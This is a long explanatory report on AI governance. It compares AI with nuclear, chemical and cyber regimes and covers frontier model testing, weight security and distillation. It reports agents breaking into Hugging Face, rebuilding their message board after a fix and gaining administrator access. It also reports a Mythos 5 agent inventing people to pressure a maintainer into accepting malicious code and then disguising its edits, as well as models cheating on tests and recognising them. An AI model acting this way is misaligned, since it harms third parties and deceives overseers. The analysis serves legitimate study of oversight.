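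The norms can restrain attackers only if victims find out who attacked them and governments are willing to say so in public, and both are difficult. On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the norms. On the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. American prosecutors took nearly five years to charge Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others, and Russia has not handed them over. Other governments could use the agreed language of the norms to condemn the attack, but the norms gave them no penalty to impose.

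Rice and Lindsey Curtet also criticise the talks for being slow, which favours countries that can afford to keep diplomats and experts in the room for years. About 30 states have set out in detail how they think international law applies, and they disagree on important points, such as how the laws of war limit cyber operations. In July 2025 the working group agreed that a permanent forum would replace it and continue the talks.

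Practical cooperation on cybersecurity has done better. National response teams warn one another about attacks, and INTERPOL, the international police organisation, sent more than 800 cybercrime reports to police in over 150 countries between 2017 and early 2025. People in these networks can help a victim without first agreeing on who the attacker was.

### Seven properties compared

| Property | Nuclear | Chemical | Cyber | AI |
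|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Designs copy; material does not | Recipes copy; each batch needs making | Code copies almost free | Weights copy almost free; running them takes hardware |
| Visibility of inputs | High: rare material, large plants, traces | Medium: many common ingredients | Low: ordinary computers | High for frontier training, low for using a finished model |
| Civilian uses | Power, medicine, research | Most of industry | Nearly everything | Nearly everything |
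| Private ownership | States led from the start | Mostly private | Mostly private | Private companies lead |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Weeks or months | Months |
| Agreement on what is dangerous | Broad | Broad | Partial | Weak |
| Capacity to act by itself | None | None | Follows written instructions | Can choose its own steps |

### Copying

*Parameters* are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A one-gigabit connection, which carries a billion bits per second, can transfer the whole model in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours.

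Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that material cannot be in two places at once. If someone steals 25 kg of uranium-235 from the fuel plant in the earlier example, the plant's books will be 25 kg short. If someone copies an AI model, the books will still balance because the original file is still there. The thief would need another 25 kg of uranium-235 to make a second bomb, but only another disk to make a second copy of the model.

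AI also leaves less time to react than nuclear material does. Even a well-prepared state would need a week or more to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, and IAEA inspectors plan around that delay. A thief could start using a copied AI model as soon as it is loaded onto suitable hardware. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fit in one server, have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold this model. That server could handle only a modest number of users, so a thief who wanted to run thousands of agents would need many more chips.

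The large size of the file gives a developer some defences. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying out a one-terabyte file takes more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. They have to monitor the traffic itself, because copying leaves the original in place and an inventory would not reveal the theft. Limiting traffic also stops being useful once the first copy gets out.

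Nuclear knowledge, like an AI model, has always been easy to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by the philosopher Toby Ord, recounts how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Even with the stolen designs, the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. A model's weights are both the design and the finished product. This makes AI different in kind from nuclear and chemical technology, but not from malicious software, which spies and criminals have copied for decades.

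### Inputs, uses and owners

Uranium enrichment requires large plants, and the uranium leaves radioactive traces, whereas AI chips give off no such signal. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through hardware, accept this limit to the comparison and also accept that the nuclear field has no equivalent to the release of trained weights. They still consider hardware the best available way to control AI, because it is tangible and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Whether states could use those chips to verify an agreement is a separate technical question.

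An AI model can become harder to detect over its life. Training a frontier model requires a data centre full of specialised chips, which, like an enrichment plant, is expensive, power-hungry and hard to hide. After somebody releases or steals the weights, the model is more like malicious software. A regime that covered only large data centres would miss most of the people who use open-weight models.

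In dealing with a wide range of civilian uses, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for AI than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its drafters could not ban chlorine, so they banned making or keeping it for use as a weapon. AI lawmakers face the same problem, but the purpose of an AI model is harder to verify. A chemical plant that makes nerve agent needs particular equipment and leaves residues, and an inspector can ask why an ink maker has bought fifty times more thiodiglycol than it could use. The same copy of a model can be used to check a hospital's software for flaws or to look for ways to break into it, and an inspector could not tell which from the weights. Evidence of purpose lies mostly in users' requests and in what the agents do. These records belong to the company that runs the model, or to nobody if users run it on their own machines.

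Private ownership is a less serious obstacle to governing AI than it might seem. Companies own most of the chemical industry, and the OPCW still inspects them, because each member state has passed laws that oblige them to report and admit inspectors. AI is unusual in how much governments rely on companies even to learn what the technology can do. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs worked for the state, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was the main source of information about what its models had done. Cyber policy has the same weakness. Rice and Lindsey Curtet point out that companies own and control most of the infrastructure, but have often been only observers in UN talks about it.

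### Speed and disagreement

The physicist Ed Lyman, quoted by Moore, notes that the IAEA's significant quantities for uranium date from 1980 and still guide its inspections. They are not obsolete because the physics of uranium has not changed, but a figure for AI is unlikely to last as long. The US government revoked its reporting threshold for large training runs within two years. It did so for political reasons, but better training methods would have weakened the threshold anyway, because they let developers reach a given ability with less computing power.

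Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but spreads much faster, so its governance must work at "software speed" and traditional treaties may be too slow. This fits the UN cyber talks, which took more than a decade to agree on eleven voluntary norms, but it is less convincing as a general rule about treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention covered Novichok before its members listed it, because the broad prohibition did not depend on the list. An AI treaty could similarly fix a duty, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, and have a technical body set the tests and thresholds and revise them every few months. The body would still need enough staff and information to keep up.

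The lack of agreement on what is dangerous is harder to overcome. In a Peking University journal article, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University write that nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not where it is, while AI regulators and developers know neither (Su and Jia, 2025, *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, roughly "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"). An IAEA inspector knows that 25 kg of missing uranium-235 is alarming, but nobody can yet say as definitely how good at virology a model must be before it becomes a threat.

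Even so, this is a difference of degree, and it may shrink. Nuclear rules also took time to agree. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and the NPT opened for signature only 22 years later. Benjamin Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw a benefit in stopping others from getting the bomb. Su and Jia add that frightening events such as the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments towards nuclear controls. AI had produced nothing comparable when they wrote, and the break-in at Hugging Face a year later was not on that scale either.

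### Acting without instructions

AI agents differ from nuclear technology and earlier malware in that they can find their own methods and work around repairs. OpenAI's agents found their own way into Hugging Face, and they rebuilt their message board after a repair had wiped it. Uranium does not spread by itself, but some computer programs do. Russian military hackers released NotPetya in Ukraine in 2017, and it paralysed the shipping company Maersk and other firms around the world. However, its programmers had written every method it used. A nuclear reactor can also fail without anyone intending it, but it cannot work around the repairs that engineers make to its containment.

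This is the one property in the table that separates AI from all three older technologies, and the older regimes are poorly prepared for it because they mostly govern what people and states do. IAEA analysts, for example, map the *acquisition paths* by which a state could obtain bomb material, without judging whether it intends to follow them. A state might divert spent fuel from a declared store, extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a secret one. The method might suit AI quite well. An analyst could trace how an agent might get from a test environment to the open internet and then to someone else's servers. But the system itself would be following that path, and a promise of good behaviour from the state in which it runs would not be enough to block it.

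How much this difference matters in practice depends on how capable and persistent the agents are. AI will resemble ordinary dual-use software more closely if developers learn to keep agents reliably within their instructions. Otherwise, an attack may come from a state that has kept all its commitments.

### Is the nuclear analogy a help or a trap?

Most of the scholars in Hatz's review know that AI differs from nuclear technology. Her main finding is that they often use the comparison in ways that don't require the two to be alike. They draw on it for ideas about deterrence and arms races that others can adapt, and for warnings such as the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in America's lead. The comparison also makes radical proposals thinkable, because serious people once proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. Even an idea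 that fails to transfer can be informative. Critics of an IAEA for AI, a proposal with its own literature, have had to explain exactly which features of software would defeat nuclear-style inspection.

Some of this work gives specific guidance. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that more complex safety technology required more trust between the two sides, because explaining it could expose secrets. The same problem would arise if an American laboratory wanted to show a Chinese one how it monitors its agents. In a model of technology races by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages a developer to deploy an immature system sooner. Hatz's review shows that scholars have found uses for the nuclear analogy, but not that governments would make better decisions by relying on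 it, and nuclear history provides only one case to learn from.

Su and Jia are more worried about the political effects of comparing AI to nuclear technology, and they see two errors in the comparison. The first is to treat the two technologies as alike because both are "disruptive". They argue that this shows only that each stood out from the other technologies of its day, which does not mean they resemble each other. The second is to treat the rivalry between the United States and China as a new Cold War. The American and Soviet economies were largely separate, while China and the United States depend heavily on each other, and many other countries and companies are now involved in AI.

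Su and Jia expect both errors to do damage. If officials think of AI as a weapon, they will want secrecy, which would hinder open research and widen the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. If latecomers expect something like the NPT, which lets the countries that got the bomb first keep it, they have a reason to develop AI quickly, before the rules shut them out. Su and Jia also suspect that some people choose the nuclear comparison for its effects, and they accuse American hawks of using it to win support for a harder line on China. They consider the internet, electricity and food safety less alarming comparisons. They also cite the American environmentalist Denis Hayes, who argued in the 1970s that nuclear power needs central control, whereas solar power suits loose, local organisation. They think AI is more like solar power.

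That last comparison fits open-weight models much better than frontier training, which only a handful of companies can afford. Su and Jia come close to conceding this when they write that controls should apply to the important components through which AI spreads, not to its final form and functions. They object to American export controls on chips, but their principle is close to the one behind nuclear controls on uranium and the proposals for governing AI through hardware.

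Mauricio Baker had already made a more hopeful case in 2023, based on how states have verified nuclear arms control, including where they failed. As Hatz summarises the argument, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty could become no worse than those states have managed with nuclear weapons, provided that states focus on things they can check, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions in advance. This answers the claim that software is impossible to verify, but the conditions are demanding. The argument also applies mainly to future training runs, because inspecting chips in data centres would not recover weights that people have already downloaded.

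Hatz and Su and Jia disagree less than their titles suggest. Hatz is thinking of researchers who compare technologies carefully and learn from the differences, while Su and Jia are thinking of ministers and voters, who may hear the word "nuclear" and think no further. Some suspicion of the nuclear comparison as a slogan is justified, but that is no reason to discard what inspectors have learned in half a century about declarations, hidden sites and governments that refuse access.

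### What AI shares with cyber policy

Rice and Lindsey Curtet argue that AI governance resembles cyber policy more than it resembles aviation, chemical or nuclear rules. Cyber technology changes quickly and uses much of the same infrastructure as AI, private companies run most of it, and attackers can be anywhere. States have found it easier to agree on how they may use cyber technology than on how to restrain innovation. Rice and Lindsey Curtet therefore recommend adapting existing cyber institutions before creating new ones, and they expect international law to cope with AI as long as negotiations focus on how AI is used.

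Much of that advice is sensible. The teams that already warn one another about software flaws could also handle warnings about AI agents, without governments first having to settle their differences over treaties. But voluntary AI norms would probably be as hard to enforce as the eleven cyber norms, and AI agents could make it even harder to establish who was behind an attack.

There are two reasons to treat this work with caution. Microsoft and two security companies helped fund it, and Rice and Lindsey Curtet want to shift some attention from the developers of AI to its users, which would suit developers. They also chose to cover only *adversarial use*, in which somebody sets out to do harm, and not malfunctions. In February 2025 their experts thought such use of AI was unlikely to change the basic nature of cyber risks in the short term.

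Seventeen months later, Hugging Face suffered an intrusion with no adversary behind it. Under one of the UN norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. The United States had not knowingly allowed anything, and OpenAI had not ordered the attack. If the victim had been a foreign company, its government could have invoked little in the norms. To cover such a case, a norm would have to set out the precautions a state must require its developers to take before they let an agent run.

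## Who tests frontier models, and what can the tests show?

Rules about what precautions to take before running an agent depend on someone finding out what the agent can do and how it tends to behave. Developers, a handful of government institutes, and independent groups such as METR, an American non-profit, test for this. Their tests can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but they provide much weaker evidence that it won't.

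### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts from a *threat model*, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. Suppose testers worry that a gang with little expertise could use a model to steal a hospital's patient records. The gang would have to get into the network, move from one machine to the next and copy the files out.

The testers then turn those steps into tasks. For cyberattacks, they often build a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which an agent has to retrieve protected data. The range stands in for the hospital, though it may lack the staff who would notice an intruder.

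The next step is *elicitation*, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so testers give the model tools, time and good instructions, and often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version. Results also depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task in 20% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>), so two careful testers could publish very different figures for the same model.

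Scoring is easy on a cyber range, where the agent either retrieves the data or doesn't. Answers about virology need grading by an expert, or by another model whose grading somebody has to check. Even when a model solves a task, the result may mislead because the model may have cheated. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in one analysis of its cyber tests that every model tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others. Testers therefore have to examine how an agent reached its answers as well as score them.

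Finally, someone, usually the developer, compares the results with a threshold, ideally set in advance, and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

Testers can't easily measure a model's ability and behaviour in the same test. They remove its safeguards to learn the most it can do, but have to leave them on to learn how it behaves in ordinary use.

### The government testers

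UK AISI tests frontier models with their filters off because developers trust it with that access, which they can also refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that both companies were reportedly going to keep new models from the institute. The institute has since published results on GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so it still tests recent models, but that doesn't establish that it had access to them before their release.

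The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed) also relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release review in May 2026, according to Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests focus on national security, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.

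CAISI can test open-weight models without their developers' agreement. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average twelve times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That finding may well be right, but CAISI's duty to protect American companies from foreign regulation gives Chinese readers a reason to discount what it publishes about Chinese models.

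China's counterpart, CnAISDA, links existing research bodies, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them abroad. Japan's institute has concentrated on guides to evaluation and to *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Singapore runs its institute from Nanyang Technological University and has led much of the international work on testing in different languages. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike the others, can rely on a law that requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

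Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network's joint tests have shown its members more about testing than about any particular model. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. For the second, members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test models in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language, and people had to check the grades given by other models. A third exercise, in 2025, covered agents, with tasks on fraud,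 leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. These results are modest, but a treaty that required models to pass a test would need this groundwork. Otherwise, a developer could choose whichever institute's method gave its model the best result.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives American developers another route to government testing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, says federal agencies must maintain a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify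 after consulting other security officials. CAISI doesn't make that decision, though its existing tests may feed into the process.

Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. A previous draft had proposed 14 to 90 days, but Trump put off signing it because he feared it would hamper competition with China, Techyes reported. The new scheme sets no minimum. Even 30 days is not long, since Anthropic took nearly that long just to check the attack on weakened AES.

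The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a bad test result gives officials no power under the scheme to stop a release. TechTarget questioned whether the scheme would stay voluntary in practice for companies that want government contracts. That doubt is fair, since a customer as large as the government could insist on participation without having the regulatory power to require it.

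Much about the testing was still undecided when Trump signed. Officials had not yet defined which models would be covered, though TechTarget expected them to include those that can find and exploit software flaws on their own, such as Claude Mythos. A threshold based on cyber ability could miss a model that is poor at hacking but dangerously good at virology. Keeping the tests secret has a purpose, because developers could train a model to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. But secrecy also prevents other governments from checking how good the American tests are, even though the same models can reach their citizens.

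### What 300 clean runs prove

If a model completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At a 1% rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. A 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses.

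| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

For more than a few dozen runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The figures in the table are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But proving that it is lower takes many more runs, and a test in which an agent works for hours on a simulated network is expensive to run 300 times, let alone three million.

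The calculation also assumes that the million uses resemble the tests. But ordinary users bring tasks that no tester thought of, and attackers look for requests that get past the safeguards. The failure rate also does not measure how bad a failure would be, and one successful attack on a power grid matters more than ten thousand rude answers.

### The British test that reached a real project

On 28 July 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier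 activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of actual harm.

The institute had been comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' filters and left the internet open so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. No agent broke out of its test environment. The staff had not told the agents to stay away from outsiders, because they thought models trained to behave well would not need that instruction.

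Agents went beyond the test in ten runs, taking 19 separate actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine out of 43 is a rate of 21%, and the usual formula gives a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%. That formula assumes the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created.

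In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. This probably encouraged it to look elsewhere, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company added that the filters it applies to generally released models were off, and that open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time. Outside experts disagreed about the institute's role. In Scientific American, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the lack of monitoring, while Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research called the exercise "good science and reasonable practice".

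Both have a point. Testers who never try an agent in realistic conditions will underestimate it, and the institute's own testers found the behaviour and published it. But the institute admitted that it had been too slow to revisit its policy on internet access as models improved, and that the alarm came from general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the test. It now requires staff to justify internet access case by case and is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

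Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents in which its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access but were actually online because of a configuration error. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts from its records and found nothing else as serious.

### When the model recognises the test

During the British test, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to find out whether this was an honest mistake. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers, who work at the institute, took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating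 that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

After about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked separately, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

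Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". The model often gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was fake. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported carrying on with the task. Their explanation, that training had favoured finishing tasks, is more speculative, since they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. For testers, this means that a questionnaire about right and wrong is a poor guide to what an agent will do in the middle of a job.

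The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given in runs where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
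| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it identified no workable way to do so, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for not attacking. But a rate of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 implies close to 300 runs or more, and if Opus 5.5 had about as many, its zero would still be compatible with a failure rate of around 1%.

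The newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. The later models may have learned to respect limits, or to recognise tests. More runs would not settle the matter, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could produce 30,000 clean runs as easily as 300. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right, though the institute's researchers do not claim to know.

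Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Some of its attacks may therefore have been moves in what it took to be a game, although they also broke the game's rules. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models also write that they are in a simulation when doing real work.

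### METR's review of Anthropic

Since no single test can settle whether a model is safe, developers have begun to combine many kinds of evidence into a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does this for *misalignment*, meaning a model's failure to act as its makers intend. It argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment the company knows about would do little harm, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. The company lists weaknesses in its case, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

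Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low in July. But their main reason, unlike Anthropic's, was that the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

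This offers little reassurance, because the safeguard is the model's limited ability, and developers are working hard to make models more capable. If METR is right, the same argument will grow weaker with each new model, even if the company's safety work gets no worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but did neither. After hearing its comments, the reviewers changed some wording and improved one method, but did not change any of their conclusions.

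Since then METR's access has improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access, along with hardware and office space, and has no veto over publication of the risk analysis. METR used this kind of wide access to study how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

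Readers have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had cut material. This is better than silent editing, and probably close to the best available while the evidence is also a trade secret, but outside scientists cannot check a conclusion when the main evidence for it is missing.

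### A shared research agenda and the case for outsiders

Researchers from rival countries and companies agree on a surprising amount of what needs fixing. Singapore's government brought many of them together in May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) appeared in July. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers of the paper, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as people from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office. Nobody from CAISI is listed.

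The contributors group the research into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they run, and preparing society for failures. They added the last as a separate area because the number of incidents convinced them that prevention alone was not enough. They want evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and secure places to run them. Developers now use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests, so the contributors want ways for people to check that supervision.

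For biological and chemical weapons, they ask for *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. Such studies would help cover what written tests miss. For open-weight models, they recommend that testers retrain a copy for harmful purposes before the developer releases the model, since someone else is likely to try afterwards.

This kind of agreement commits nobody to much. Contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers or governments, and a list of research priorities provides no funding. Casper and Mindermann also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers had too little incentive to use them. Better science won't change those incentives, which is one reason to involve testers who do not work for the developer.

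A company that tests its own model chooses the questions, grades the answers and makes money if the model passes. Its staff may be honest and still stop looking for problems once the results are good enough. In its review, METR accepted the company's conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning, which shows that an outsider can add something even with little access. An outsider can also compare developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study, assesses the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

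Outside testing also carries risks, because each additional group that runs a frontier model without its filters creates another place where the model could leak or cause harm, as the British institute and Anthropic's evaluation partner both discovered. These risks are a reason to use fewer, better-guarded evaluators, with monitoring from the start. They don't justify leaving the work to developers, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test that OpenAI ran itself.

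An evaluator that is organizationally separate from a developer may still lack independence if it relies on the developer for access. METR has access because Anthropic consents, and the British institute found in September that such consent has limits. Even a scrupulous evaluator in that position has some reason to be tactful. A legal right to test models and publish the findings would remove that pressure, but the law would bind only developers within its jurisdiction.

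## How do states and companies limit who gets frontier models and chips?

A government cannot regulate a developer in another country, but it can try to keep that developer from getting frontier models and chips. A model's abilities spread in three main ways: someone steals the weights, a rival trains its own model on the original's answers (distillation), or the developer releases the weights for anyone to download. Companies can make theft harder and distillation slower, but they cannot recall weights they have released. Chip controls affect all three, because anyone who obtains a model still needs hardware to run it at scale, and far more to train a successor.

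### Guarding the weights

Specialists discuss model theft using a scale from the American research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) rates a developer's defences by the most capable attacker they could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker the defences are meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional criminal looking for easy targets |
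| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate, or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation |
| 5 | The same agency when the theft is a top priority |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, describes research that identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which attackers could manage each. One of the researchers runs Irregular. Levels 4 and 5 differ in how much the state wants the model. An agency that makes the theft a priority can spend years on it and use methods that nobody outside it has seen.

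The leading laboratories don't publish their security levels, so the speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* could offer only a personal estimate of where they stand. Level 5 is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 requirements first issued in March, aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. If that timetable is realistic, a determined state has a fair chance of stealing a frontier model before then.

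The insider at level 3 may now be an AI agent rather than a person. During the July 2026 tests, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters without a spy's help.

Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scale to that knowledge, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. An engineer can pass on some of it in a short conversation, which limits on network traffic would not prevent.

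### Distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. According to their joint advisory on distillation (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

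The agencies give plenty of detail, but some of it is inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Even if this is a mistake, it doesn't refute the general charge, but it is a reason to want the underlying evidence.

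A public service is hard to guard against distillation because a rival wants the same answers the service provides to ordinary users. Suppose a company wants a million answers in 30 days and spreads its questions over 1,000 accounts. Each account then asks about 33 questions a day, no more than a busy programmer might. The agencies describe resellers, known as "transfer stations", that get around bans on Chinese customers, and software that switches to another route when a developer blocks the first. Detecting the pattern may require comparing accounts at several companies, so the agencies want developers and cloud providers to share what they see.

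The agencies also advise developers to look for new accounts that use their full allowance at once, and to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A model trained on altered answers would be a worse copy. But a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing it, and the agencies report that Chinese companies already check for such tampering.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US claims about distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese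 companies.

Both governments call distillation legitimate and useful. The American agencies object to companies that disguise who they are and break the terms of service, and pointing out that everyone distils doesn't answer that objection. But breaking a company's terms is mainly a commercial wrong, and much of the agencies' concern is about American "technological leadership". The narrower security problem is that a company that distils a model acquires some of its abilities and then decides for itself which safeguards to add, if any.

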